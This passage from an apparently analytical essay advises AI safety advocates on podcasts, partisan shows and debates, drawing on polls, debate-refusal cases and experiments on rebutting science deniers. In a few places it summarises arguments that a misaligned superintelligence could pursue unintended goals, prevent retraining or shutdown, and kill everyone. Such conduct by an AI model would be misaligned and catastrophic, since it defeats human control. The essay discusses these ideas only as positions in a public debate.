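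The strategy depends on people seeing that the declaration has supporters on both sides. A Democrat who distrusts Bannon also sees Rice's name, and a Republican who distrusts Rice also sees Beck's, so neither can easily dismiss the declaration as the other party's project. But this only works on people who see the whole list, and someone who comes across a clip of Tegmark on *War Room* sees only Bannon. An advocate could reduce the problem by naming the other side's supporters during each interview, so that the clip shows support from both sides.

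A coalition this broad needs a declaration that covers many issues. The declaration would prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in", which is close to what many advocates want. It would also require labels on AI-generated content, criminal penalties for some executives, protection against AI monopolies and a ban on legal personhood for AI. It doesn't mention extinction. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the new allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. An advocate speaking for the declaration would therefore have to defend many policies that have little to do with catastrophe, and raise that risk separately.

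In September the institute put Sanders and Bannon on the same stage in Washington, at an event it called the Pro-Human Assembly. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders said regulating AI was "as American as apple pie" and belonged to neither side, but also called Trump's ignorance of AI "truly embarrassing". The remark about Trump could easily have put off Republicans who might have agreed with him about regulation.

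### What allies bring with them

Bannon and Sanders want different restrictions on AI, which matters more than their different reasons for wanting them. Their positions on China are nearly opposite. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party first, and to cut off China's supply of American chips. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also told the assembly that Congress was too slow and the president would have to act alone.

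Cutting off China's supply of chips might slow it down or give America something to bargain with. It might also convince China's leaders that talk of a joint pause was a trick. An advocate who believes, as MIRI does, that only an international halt would be enough should say so on *War Room*, because otherwise listeners will assume that guest and host want the same thing.

Humans First is a useful test of whether allies bring unrelated causes with them. Allen left *War Room* to help start this advocacy group, which the Center for AI Safety originally incubated and which calls itself nonpartisan. More than fifty people came to its town hall in Manhattan in March 2026, which Spitfire News attended. The three organisers who spoke all had backgrounds in left-wing organising, and some of the audience wore merchandise for the city's socialist mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Allen, a Trump voter, sat in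 a back corner. The group's director of conservative coalitions, Amy Kremer, co-founded Women for Trump and helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

Nearly everyone in the audience raised a hand when asked if mass surveillance worried them. Yet Humans First supports a Florida bill proposed by Governor Ron DeSantis that would require children to get parental permission before using companion chatbots. Spitfire News argues that enforcing such a law would probably mean checking adults' identity documents too, which would increase surveillance. The organisers mentioned the bill only briefly, in answer to a question. Allen dismissed the backlash against age checks, and the group's left coalition director said he had made "weird bedfellows". So the alliance did bring in another cause, which this audience might have opposed if the organisers had explained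 it.

The town hall is weaker evidence on whether allies leave. People on the left attended even though the organisers were open online about having Trump-supporting members, but some attendees may not have seen this. Teachers' and actors' unions signed the declaration alongside Bannon, but the list of signatories leaves out anyone who refused to sign because of who else was on it, and nobody has counted those refusals.

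In May 2026 Humans First organised a letter to Trump from more than 60 of his allies, including Bannon and Kremer. It asked for mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful AI systems before release, and compared them to nuclear technology and aviation, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Bannon had already signed two calls to prohibit superintelligence, so the letter asked for less than he had supported. The dangers it listed were bioweapons, attacks on infrastructure and manipulation of financial markets. An AI safety advocate could have written most of this, which counts against the fear that a host with religious motives will demand something useless.

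The letter praised the leadership Trump had shown "throughout your presidency" and used the language of America First. This tone may have been necessary, since the letter was meant to persuade Trump, and Axios thought that pressure from his own supporters would be harder for the White House to ignore. But the left-wing organisers in Manhattan belonged to the group behind the letter. People who join a cross-party campaign may have to explain its praise for a politician they oppose.

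### Whether concern has divided by party

In a Pew survey that Salon cited in 2025, 64% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans worried that regulation of AI would not go far enough, only a modest gap. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in September 2026.

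The gap was eight points in the first survey and 24 in the second, but that doesn't prove that it tripled, because Pew asked about regulation and YouGov's figures count only the people who chose "very serious". Two parties can agree that a danger is real but differ a lot in how strongly they feel about it. Independents were much closer to Democrats than to Republicans, as one would expect if Trump's enthusiasm for AI had reassured his own voters. But Republicans might also worry less because their party is in charge of the response.

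People in different parties still agree on other questions, including the one about AI's pace. Ortutay and Sanders reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. A guest on a conservative show can therefore talk about human control without asking listeners to go against their party, as long as the host doesn't make the conversation about Trump's performance.

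Polls differ on which party has the advantage on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more to handle AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described a significant Democratic advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, few people thought either party had an advantage. The most likely explanation is that most voters haven't yet decided which party they trust more on AI, so the cues they get over the next year or two could matter more than usual.

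Political spending could polarise AI safety before podcast appearances do. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology investors close to Trump already call safety advocates "doomers" and accuse them of promoting rules that favour Anthropic. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the newspaper that spending by the opposing camps had polarised the field, so policymakers saw AI safety as something to either embrace or resist. An advocate who avoids every partisan show would still be on one side of that dispute.

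### What to settle before accepting

Megyn Kelly's episode with Tristan Harris also covered other topics, which suggests that advocates should find out what else a show will cover that day. They can ask the producer who else is appearing, whether the host plans to ask about an election or a bill, and whether the show will publish the interview separately. It also helps to decide in advance how to decline a question about immigration or Trump's character. They could say, "I came to talk about AI, and I want people who disagree about that to work together on this," which is a bit stiff but gives a hostile editor little to use.

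The advocate should also know who is speaking to the other camp, and roughly when. One person can speak to both camps, as Soares did, or an organisation can send different people. A promise to appear on the other side's shows later is worth less, since the first clip may circulate for months before there is a second. If no show on the other side wants the guest, the invitation may still be worth accepting, but the guest should expect to become known as one party's expert.

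Finally, the guest needs an answer to questions about the host. When Spitfire News wrote about Humans First, it introduced Bannon as a close associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and noted that Bannon had gone to jail for refusing to testify about the attempt to overturn the 2020 election. A reporter could ask any of his guests about either fact. "I'd make the same argument to anybody with an audience, and last month I made it to Sanders's" is a reasonable defence if it is true. It is much weaker if the guest praised the host on air or borrowed his language about traitors. Some employers and funders will not accept even a good answer, so a speaker who depends on them should ask before the recording.

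## Hostile hosts and staged debates

The best-known refusal of a staged debate came from Peter Hotez, a vaccine scientist who helped develop a low-cost Covid vaccine. In June 2023 Joe Rogan interviewed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then a presidential candidate and later US health secretary. Kennedy repeated his claim that routine vaccinations cause autism, according to TheWrap's *Joe Rogan Offers $100,000 to Leading Vaccine Researcher to Debate RFK Jr*. On 17 June Hotez shared an article criticising the interview, and Rogan responded by offering $100,000 to a charity of Hotez's choice if he would debate Kennedy on the show. Logically Facts' *The Joe Rogan Experience* reports that other people's pledges raised the total to more than $600,000. The American Medical Association's interview *Dr. Peter Hotez on the anti-science movement and declining Joe Rogan’s debate* puts it at $2 million.

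Hotez declined the debate but offered to appear alone, as he had in April 2020. Rogan called this a "non-answer". NTD's *Vaccine Scientist Peter Hotez Responds to Joe Rogan's Call to Debate RFK* quotes a television interview in which Hotez said that scientists write papers and don't typically hold debates. He also didn't want to turn the podcast into "the Jerry Springer show", an American talk show whose guests screamed at and sometimes hit each other.

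### Reasons to refuse and reasons to go

The main reason to refuse was false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally supported when they aren't. A listener who couldn't judge the research might have heard Kennedy and Hotez debate as equals and concluded that scientists were split. Debates also favor confident falsehoods, because a claim takes less time to make than to refute. If Kennedy made a claim every 15 seconds and Hotez needed a minute to answer each one, five minutes of claims would take 20 minutes to answer. Rogan offered unlimited time, but many listeners would have left before Hotez finished.

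The Daily Beast's *Here's Why Legitimate Scientists Should Debate RFK Jr* urged Hotez to accept and expose Kennedy as "the unhinged crank that he is". This assumes Hotez would have won, but being good at vaccine research doesn't make anyone good at debating. A better reason to accept was that Kennedy could reach Rogan's audience with or without a scientist there to answer him. According to Fox News' *Peter Hotez says he doesn't want to debate vaccines with Robert Kennedy*, Kennedy's campaign said Rogan had already invited him back whatever Hotez decided.

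Refusing to debate was also unpleasant for Hotez. WBUR's *Nobel Prize-nominated infectious disease doc targeted by anti-vaccine groups after refusing debate* (2023) describes harassment, threats and public confrontations, and Elon Musk said Hotez was "afraid of a public debate". Accepting might not have spared him, since the AMA interviewer said aggression against scientists had been growing for years.

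Hotez's offer to appear alone was a sensible compromise. He could have answered Kennedy's claims in front of the same audience with only Rogan to interrupt him. But because he had just criticised the show in public, Rogan made the invitation a public challenge, and any answer except yes looked like a retreat. An AI safety advocate who wants a solo interview with a hostile host would probably do better to ask for it privately, before any quarrel starts.

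### Experiments on answering a science denier

In 2019 the psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch published six online experiments on what happens when someone answers a science denier and when nobody does. They defined a science denier as someone who accepts evidence only if it confirms what they already believe. The 1,773 participants, in Germany and the United States, heard or read a radio discussion about vaccination against an invented disease in five experiments and about action on climate change in the other.

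The denier in the vaccine discussions argued that nobody should expect people to take a vaccine that was not 100% safe, and that the health authorities were untrustworthy. Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. The first heard no reply. The second heard a topic rebuttal, in which an advocate gave the facts, such as the vaccine's good safety record. The third heard a technique rebuttal, which exposed the trick in the argument, for instance by pointing out that no medical product, not even aspirin, can be 100% safe. The fourth heard both. All participants rated their attitude and their intention to act before and after the discussion.

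The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people differ from one another. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Comparison | Attitude | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| After the discussion compared with before, all groups | −0.32 | −0.21 |
| Any reply compared with none | +0.49 | +0.57 |
| Topic rebuttal compared with no topic rebuttal | +0.21 | +0.33 |
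| Technique rebuttal compared with no technique rebuttal | +0.31 | +0.31 |
| Both rebuttals compared with one | +0.14 | +0.09 |

An effect of 0.49 means the denier did less damage to the typical participant who got a rebuttal than to about 69% of those who got none. The two kinds of rebuttal worked about equally well, and chance could explain the small extra benefit of combining them, so an advocate can prepare whichever comes more easily.

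Schmid and Betsch found no sign that replying to a vaccine denier backfired, even among American conservatives and people with little confidence in vaccines. The denier did the most damage in these groups, and replies seemed to help them at least as much as anyone else. Schmid and Betsch did not design the experiments to compare such groups, so these findings are only suggestive.

Even with an advocate present, the discussion usually did some damage overall, so these results don't mean that an advocate should accept every debate. Schmid and Betsch made an exception for cases where refusing would cancel the event, because a cancelled debate does no damage. They also accepted that an advocate might have to stay away if the format was not serious or the advocate's safety was at risk.

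The scripted advocate also had an easier job than Hotez would have had. He could answer each argument in full, without interruption, and the denier never responded to his answers. Participants gave their second ratings immediately afterwards, so the study could not measure how long the benefit lasted or whether it would have changed what they did.

Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, tested what a broadcaster could do to help. In three laboratory experiments, 887 people, nearly all of them German university students, watched a mock television discussion about the same invented disease. Some saw three advocates facing three deniers, and others saw five advocates facing one. In the first two experiments, only one person from each side spoke. In the third, everyone spoke, but each side divided the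 same arguments among its members.

Outnumbering the denier did not reliably help. It explained at most 0.6% of the variation in how far attitudes or intentions moved, while a reply from an advocate explained 6% to 13% in the two larger experiments. This may be because the advocates, who all worked for the same agency, sounded like a single source. If so, a safety advocate would gain little by bringing two colleagues from the same organisation.

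Forewarning the audience helped a little. Before the discussion, some participants read a short explanation of false balance, which did not say whether the programme they were about to see was an example of it. In one experiment, the warning explained 1.9% of the variation in how much attitudes changed and 3.7% of the variation in how much intentions changed. In the next, it explained 1.8% for intentions, but its effect on attitudes was too small to distinguish from chance. The warning worked whether or not an advocate replied. Schmid and colleagues caution that it might work less well on people with less education than the students they tested.

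These experiments also give a rough idea of when refusing is better. Let A be the damage an opponent does when an advocate answers, U the damage when nobody does, and p the chance that the event goes ahead with nobody in the advocate's place. Accepting costs A and refusing costs p × U on average, so accepting is better if:

p > A ÷ U

The results of the two larger 2020 experiments imply that an answered denier did roughly 12% to 45% as much damage as an unanswered one, depending on the experiment and on whether the measure was attitudes or intentions. On those figures, an advocate should accept an invitation if the opponent would more likely than not appear unanswered should the advocate refuse. Hotez was almost certain that Kennedy would. Refusing does much less harm if a capable colleague would take the advocate's place. The rule does not account for harm to the advocate's reputation or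 safety.

### How far the vaccine evidence applies to AI

Experts disagree widely about the risk of extinction from AI, whereas they broadly agree that vaccines are safe, so a debate between an AI safety advocate and a sceptic is not automatically false balance. It might even exaggerate support for the advocate's view. If one guest says that doom is nearly certain and the other says there is no danger, a listener who averages the two views will end up near 50%, ten times the median estimate of 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023.

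Each side also accuses the other of ignoring the evidence. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, invited a co-writer of the film *Don't Look Up*, in which politicians and the media dismiss an approaching comet, and challenged him to see AI as that kind of threat. In this comparison, AI sceptics are like the people who dismiss the comet. Critics reply that the advocates lack evidence. Schmid and Betsch chose subjects on which the science was settled, so their experiments can't show who is right about AI.

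This makes technique rebuttals risky. The denier in the vaccine experiments demanded 100% safety, which Schmid and Betsch call an impossible expectation. Roman Yampolskiy's insistence on a safety mechanism that never fails sounds similar, and a well-prepared opponent could accuse him of the same trick. He could reasonably answer that one bad reaction to a vaccine leaves everyone else alive and able to learn from it, while one failure to control a superintelligence might not, but he would have to argue for this. Accusing the opponent of denialism instead would mostly show listeners that the two guests disliked each other, without explaining why the two cases differ.

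The advice to be there and answer probably applies to AI. Listeners moved towards a claim when nobody answered it, and nothing suggests this happens only with false claims about vaccines. Topic rebuttals should carry over too. Schmid and Betsch sorted most arguments against vaccines into five topics, so an advocate needs to prepare only five answers. AI sceptics also tend to repeat a few objections. They say people could switch a dangerous system off, that chatbots only predict text, that companies exaggerate the danger to sell products, that China would build superintelligence anyway, and that present harms matter more. A guest can have a one-minute answer ready for each.

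The exception for cancelled debates applies less well to AI safety advocates. Participants in the vaccine studies had just read that vaccination was recommended, so cancelling the discussion would have protected an opinion Schmid and Betsch wanted people to keep. AI safety advocates want to change policy, and a cancelled debate doesn't help them do that. If an advocate expects to gain more listeners than they lose, A is negative and the rule above always favours going.

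A forewarning could be useful in debates about AI, but the message would have to be different. A host might tell the audience that experts disagree widely and that many hold neither of the views being debated. Nobody has tested this, and a hostile host may not agree to say it.

### When the host is the opponent

In some hostile interviews, the host argues against the advocate instead of inviting a second guest to do so. Adam Becker could do this on his podcast, as could Emily Bender and Alex Hanna on theirs. The host also chooses the questions, may edit the recording and can keep criticising the guest after the interview ends.

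Refusing seldom prevents the attack, however, as Bender and Hanna's show about the Sanders panel illustrates. By the reasoning above, p is close to 1 for a show like theirs, which favours accepting if the guest will be able to finish an answer. The best way to find out is to listen to an earlier interview with a guest who disagreed with the host. If the host let that guest finish and described their views accurately, even a very critical interview may be worth doing. If the show has never had such a guest, the advocate could ask for a short first conversation on one agreed question.

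Regular listeners to a show that mocks talk of extinction mostly come for the mockery, so few of them will change their minds. But few agreed with the advocate to begin with, so the advocate has little support to lose. The appearance will probably affect those listeners less than people who later see a clip.

### The Munk Debate

The Munk Debates, a Canadian series that polls its audience before and after each event, provide the closest thing to a measured result for a debate about AI risk. In June 2023, Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed it.

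According to Shared Hallucination's *The Doom Cartel*, support for the motion fell from 67% to 64% in an audience of about 3,000. In this debate series, the side that gains votes wins, so Bengio and Tegmark lost even though nearly two thirds of the audience still agreed with them.

Net persuasion was about minus three points, or roughly 90 people if everyone voted both times. This is weak evidence that the audience found LeCun and Mitchell more convincing, because Bengio and Tegmark started with twice as many supporters to lose. If 9% of each camp had switched sides, the motion would have lost about 6 points and gained about 3, which matches the actual result. Support would also have fallen to 64% if nobody had changed their mind but about 250 of the motion's 2,010 supporters had skipped the second vote.

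The Toronto result looks much worse than Nate Soares's net gain of 26 points at Harvard, but Soares had no opponent, and the two events measured different things. Someone whose estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 5% to 20% would have counted as a gain at Harvard. In Toronto the same person might have voted for the motion both times, since even a 5% chance is arguably an existential threat. A yes-or-no vote misses most of the ways a debate could change how worried people are.

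If Bengio and Tegmark had declined, the organisers could have found other speakers, and less able ones might have lost more votes. A debate in front of a large audience can be worth doing even if the guests expect to lose a few votes in the hall, provided the recording or news coverage reaches new people. The votes don't measure whether this debate did so.

### Yudkowsky's paid debate

Eliezer Yudkowsky's debate with an anonymous opponent in May 2026 went badly in a different way. Shapira moderated it and published it on a separate channel of his own. He said that it was not part of *Doom Debates*, though people often describe it as an episode of that show. In a livestream on 1 May, *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?*, Shapira (2026) set out the arrangements. He planned to record on 4 May, and the podcast announced the video the next day.

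The announcement called the opponent a "Secret AI Lab Director", which viewers had no way to check. He had put $10,000 in escrow, which Yudkowsky would receive simply for turning up. Shapira said Yudkowsky didn't need the money but thought people should have a way to show they really wanted to debate him.

The deposit showed that the opponent wanted the event, but not that he wanted to argue about AI. He had taunted Yudkowsky for weeks, accusing him of backing out, and he predicted that Shapira would refuse to publish the recording. Shapira wasn't an ideal moderator either. He shares Yudkowsky's view of the danger, and although the opponent was about to rely on him to be fair, Shapira and his producer jokingly tried during the livestream to work out the opponent's identity from a screenshot of his phone. They stopped after some viewers objected.

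The opponent began the debate by announcing that he forfeited, then interrupted and swore for most of an hour. Less than a month after the attack on Sam Altman's home, he repeatedly demanded that Yudkowsky disavow violence against AI researchers, which Yudkowsky did several times. The opponent offered little argument about whether Yudkowsky was right about AI and told viewers to ask a chatbot. Yudkowsky interrupted too, and Shapira mostly stepped in only to enforce turns.

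Four days after the recording, Shapira's show notes for *Doom Debates!* listed a segment called "Liron's Jerry Springer Moment" and a viewer's comment that the debate was "Already Unhinged" after five minutes. This was the kind of event Hotez had refused to join. Shapira also wrote that Yudkowsky wanted a second round.

The video's roughly 17,000 early views were too few to have much direct effect on public opinion, so any harm was mostly to Yudkowsky's reputation. The debate did put his rejection of violence on record again, but he could have done that in writing or in an interview with almost anyone. It is hard to see why an advocate who doesn't need the fee would have accepted this debate.

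Shapira had hosted a more conventional debate six months earlier. In Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), Tegmark defended the ban on superintelligence his institute had called for, and Ball, a policy researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, opposed it. Both used their own names, had reputations to protect and knew exactly what they were arguing about. One comparison can't prove that these conditions explain the difference between the debates, but an advocate can ask for all of them.

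### Terms to settle before accepting

An advocate should first ask the producer what will happen if they decline. The show might find another advocate, drop the subject, or let the opponent speak alone. If the opponent will appear anyway, the experiments support going. The producer benefits from making the event sound inevitable, so the advocate should also ask whether the opponent has already agreed to appear alone.

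The opponent should have a name and a record that the advocate can look up, because someone with no reputation at stake can wreck a debate with few consequences. Some opponents have good reason to stay anonymous. For example, an employee of an AI company might lose their job for speaking. In that case, the moderator can check who the person is, keep the name private and tell the audience what the check confirmed.

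Both sides also need to agree on the exact question. Someone who puts the risk at 10% can defend stricter regulation but would struggle to defend the claim that AI will kill everyone. They should not let a producer use that claim as the debate's title. A policy question, like the one Tegmark and Ball discussed, also gives listeners something to support afterwards.

The moderator matters most when someone breaks the rules. A moderator who hardly intervenes gives an advantage to whoever is willing to shout. Both guests should trust the moderator, who should have permission to mute a microphone and end the recording early. If money is involved, the agreement can make payment depend on conduct. For example, Yudkowsky's opponent could have put up a second deposit that would go to charity if Shapira had to stop the debate.

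Guests should have uninterrupted time to answer, because the advocates in the experiments had it. Each side could open for eight minutes, then the two could take turns asking one question, with two minutes for each answer. This would stop either guest from making claims faster than the other can respond. A coin toss can decide who speaks last. A fixed finishing time is better than Rogan's unlimited one, which favours whoever has more stamina.

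The advocate should also record the whole event and get written permission to publish the recording. If the host then releases a misleading clip, the advocate can show what came before and after it. The same right would have reassured Yudkowsky's opponent, who expected Shapira to suppress the video. A live broadcast makes suppression even harder, but Shapira rejected one partly because the opponent might accidentally reveal his identity and nobody could edit it out.

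Some disagreements may suit another format better. The television presenter and former poker player Liv Boeree hosted what she calls an anti-debate between Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Boeree explains in *Anti-Debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI Policy* that the two men began with an ordinary debate about whether governments should regulate advanced AI. Each then had to make the best case for the other's view, look for weaknesses in his own, and help find a solution that neither had started with. She calls the format experimental and has not reported whether it changes listeners' minds. A guest would at least find it hard to get through the exercise by shouting, and a hostile opponent's reaction to being offered this format would be informative.

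If the host rejects reasonable terms, the advocate can still offer to come on alone, as Hotez did. Keeping the terms short and in writing also helps, because an advocate whom the host later calls a coward can publish them and let people judge whether the terms were reasonable.

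## Interviews with unprepared hosts

When a guest skips a step in an argument, an unprepared host may not know to ask for it, and listeners get lost. An unprepared host may also let weak claims pass because they can't tell which ones are weak, whereas a hostile host at least challenges the guest. The guest may not notice either problem because the conversation stays friendly.

Listeners get lost more easily when the inferential distance is long. This is the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and the speaker's conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument has at least six:

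1. Companies may build AI that outperforms all of humanity at every mental task.
2. Training rewards an AI's behaviour but doesn't let anyone choose its goals.
3. Its goals will therefore differ from the ones its builders intended.
4. In pursuing those goals, it will use up things people need to live.
5. People won't be able to stop it.
6. The first failure will kill everyone, so nobody will get to learn from it.

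Suppose an argument has six steps, 90% of the remaining listeners follow each one, and nobody who gets lost catches up. Then 53% (0.9⁶) follow the argument to the end. If the host asks for an explanation at every step, and this helps half of those who would otherwise get lost, 95% follow each step and about 74% reach the end. The percentages are invented, and people who understand one step are probably more likely than average to understand the next, which would reduce the losses. Still, a host who asks for explanations may help the guest more than one who nods along.

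### Two cryptocurrency hosts

The hosts of Bankless' 98-minute episode *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, had planned to end by discussing how AI might affect cryptocurrency. They dropped the topic because nothing else on their list seemed to matter after Yudkowsky told them that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone.

In the introduction, which they recorded afterwards, Adams said the conversation had left him shaken and warned listeners to skip it if they weren't ready for an existential crisis. He wanted to refute some of what he had heard but admitted he didn't know enough to disagree with any of it.

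The two hosts asked most of the questions a newcomer would ask, such as whether ChatGPT was dangerous, why an AI would hate people, whether good AIs could fight bad ones and why everyone couldn't just agree to be careful. Yudkowsky answered several of them very clearly. He said that ChatGPT wasn't smart enough to be a threat, and that an AI needn't hate people to kill them if it had another use for their atoms. Good AIs couldn't fight the bad ones, he said, because nobody knew how to make a good one.

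The hosts did much worse at testing what Yudkowsky told them. Adams asked him for the best version of his opponents' arguments, but combined this with questions about whether his view was the consensus and why other smart people weren't as alarmed. Yudkowsky said it wasn't the consensus, complained that eminent critics hadn't engaged with the arguments, and called the better-informed critics too optimistic, but he didn't say what any of them believed. Later he named the researcher Paul Christiano as the person with a coherent technical view opposed to his own, and neither host asked what that view was.

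The hosts also didn't ask whether a chemist would find Yudkowsky's account of the end of the world plausible. In it, an AI emails instructions to laboratories that make DNA and proteins, then pays somebody to mix the results. This eventually produces microscopic machines that multiply using air and sunlight, and everyone on Earth dies at the same moment. In a follow-up session, Hoffman objected that the argument seemed to need technology that doesn't exist. Yudkowsky answered that a smarter AI would invent it, just as humans invented things chimpanzees couldn't. That is a fair reason to expect surprises from a superintelligence, but it doesn't show that these particular machines could work.

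The hosts might have done better on politics, where they needed no technical knowledge. Yudkowsky told them that anyone hoping for a political solution hadn't understood the technical problem, but a few weeks later he published his *TIME* essay calling for a halt. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had thought governments were very unlikely to agree to one, but friends kept telling him that people outside the tech industry saw things differently. A host who understood voters could have told him the same in February, even without knowing anything about AI.

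Adams compared himself to a patient whose doctor has told him he is dying. The comparison gave Yudkowsky a doctor's authority, but a doctor's prognosis rests on what happened to earlier patients, and nobody has yet watched a superintelligence take over. To his credit, Adams then asked for second opinions, and Yudkowsky suggested several people, including Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson. But the hosts had already begun spreading Yudkowsky's claim themselves. They publicly released Bankless' *DEBRIEF* (2023), a type of discussion they normally kept for paying subscribers, with the note "The fate of humanity might depend on it."

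### What an informed host could have asked

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, wrote a long reply to the episode, *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Two of his objections would have made good interview questions.

Yudkowsky had argued that evolution selected humans purely for spreading their genes, yet produced people who use condoms, so training an AI to do one thing may produce an AI that wants another. A host could have asked, for example, "Evolution could only shape how we learn and what we find rewarding, but training changes an AI's thinking directly. Why should training go wrong in the same way?"

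Pope adds that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution had no way to make them value it, whereas an AI will presumably learn what human values are during training. He compares evolution's task to landing a plane at a particular airport by changing only the plane's shape before take-off. Yudkowsky could have replied that an AI may understand human values without sharing them, and that direct changes are little comfort if the trainers don't know what they have changed. Listeners would then have heard what the two men disagree about.

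Yudkowsky asked listeners to picture a giant sphere of possible minds, with all of humanity in one tiny corner. The other question a host could have asked is why the AIs that companies build would come from all over that sphere. Pope thinks they won't, because developers use a few similar methods and mostly train on human writing. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 numbers, although the network had nearly 30 million. This suggests that training explores a small part of what is possible. It is weaker evidence that the resulting AIs would have goals like ours, since two systems can recognise pictures in the same way and still be used for opposite purposes.

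Most podcast listeners wouldn't have been able to follow Pope's essay *My Objections* either. One person who read it on the Effective Altruism Forum and didn't work in machine learning thanked him for it but found it so dense that they had to write their own summary. Pope also mentions Hanson's observation that small groups with surprising beliefs develop a private vocabulary, which sceptical outsiders seldom bother to learn. Outsiders then argue about whether the conclusion sounds plausible instead of addressing the specific arguments. Adams and Hoffman were such outsiders, although they had more goodwill than most sceptics.

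Yudkowsky was surprised that anyone would criticize in detail an unscripted introduction for beginners when he had set out the arguments properly in writing. A reader replied that this happens when someone speaks to people who don't know their work, and that the episode never mentioned the essay Yudkowsky had in mind. A guest can avoid this by recommending one piece of writing during the interview.

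The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding about Yudkowsky's statement that current AI doesn't get smarter as you run it. Pope had taken this as a broader claim about whether AI can improve itself. Yudkowsky explained that he only meant a model like GPT-4 doesn't learn from each use. Pope added the correction, though he still disagreed. An informed host could have cleared this up by asking Yudkowsky what he meant.

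### Ross Scott and the meaning of intelligence

In May 2023 Yudkowsky talked for two hours and 43 minutes with Ross Scott, who makes videos about games and doubted that AI would end humanity. Afterwards Scott wrote down what he had been trying to say, because he isn't good at thinking on the fly. In Accursed Farms' *Discussion / debate with AI expert Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he put the whole disagreement down to whether AI would make the jump to actual intelligence. Yudkowsky expected that it would, while Scott saw software that was only getting better at imitating intelligence. Scott couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky had taken this jump on faith or had justified it in a way that Scott had missed.

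Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on that jump, at least not in Scott's sense. Several viewers pointed out that a system could be dangerous because of what it can do, whether or not it thinks as people do. One of them traced the confusion to the start of the conversation, when Yudkowsky was asked whether a dangerous AI would be more like a set of useful tools or a machine that lightning brings to life, and he chose the second. The viewer thought he meant that an AI's abilities emerge without anyone designing them, but the answer made the danger sound like the machine becoming conscious.

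Yudkowsky already had a good way to clear this up. On Bankless, he had talked about Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human player. If he had asked Scott whether Stockfish really understands chess, and then whether the answer would help Scott beat it, they might have agreed to set aside the question of whether AI is really intelligent. They could then have argued about whether AI will become that good at everything else, which Scott had reason to doubt.

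According to the same viewer, Yudkowsky had asked Scott not to read anything in preparation, perhaps so that he could practise explaining his ideas to someone who didn't know them. This has some merit because a host who knows nothing gets lost in the same places as the audience, but the guest has to notice when the host is lost. One viewer gave up after an hour because the conversation seemed to be going in circles, and another said Scott had "the patience of a saint". It might have helped if Scott had written out his two points beforehand and Yudkowsky had repeated them back to him before answering.

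### Nate Soares at the Comedy Cellar

In December 2025 Nate Soares went on *Live from the Table*, a podcast from the Comedy Cellar, a New York comedy club. The hosts were Dan Naturman and Periel Aschenbrand. The Comedy Cellar's *AI Expert and NYT Bestselling Author of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone* introduces Soares as the head of MIRI, a former engineer at Google and Microsoft, and a former contractor for the US Department of Defense.

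A newcomer deciding whether to believe Soares might rely heavily on such a list. Writing software for Google doesn't qualify anyone to predict human extinction, and the introduction doesn't indicate that other experts disagree with him. Soares can't count on a comedy show to correct that impression, so doing so is partly his responsibility.

He had met harder questions by then. Two months earlier he had talked to Spencer Greenberg, a mathematician who interviews researchers about their ideas. The questions in the notes to Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) include how far human evolution is a useful comparison for AI training, which is more or less Pope's objection, and whether AI differs fundamentally from dangers such as nuclear weapons and pandemics. A guest who goes from a show like Greenberg's to a comedy podcast can raise the best of these questions without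 waiting for the hosts to ask them.

Unlike many journalists, comedians lose nothing by admitting they don't understand. A host also doesn't need to be a specialist to press a guest, as Hank Green showed when he interviewed Soares.

### Ezra Klein, a prepared host

Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist, knew the subject and was fairly sympathetic when he interviewed Yudkowsky in October 2025. In *How Afraid of the A.I. Apocalypse Should We Be?*, he argued that AI companies can already get their systems to do roughly what people want most of the time, and that they can correct mistakes and give feedback as the systems improve. He thought this might take them a long way.

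LessWrong users mostly share Yudkowsky's concern, but his response disappointed many of them. One thought Yudkowsky disdained Klein's suggestion too much to engage with it. Another was frustrated for most of the episode because Yudkowsky kept turning to analogies with no obvious connection to the question. This listener's friend, a fan of Klein's, was lost too. Many commenters on the video also found Yudkowsky confusing and thought he used too many metaphors.

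Another LessWrong user pointed out that good replies to Klein existed but hardly came up. Systems that mostly do what we want are fine as long as we can retrain them or switch them off. A system far more capable than its makers might prevent both, so its makers would have to get it right the first time. Yudkowsky has made this argument for years and could have given it in two sentences.

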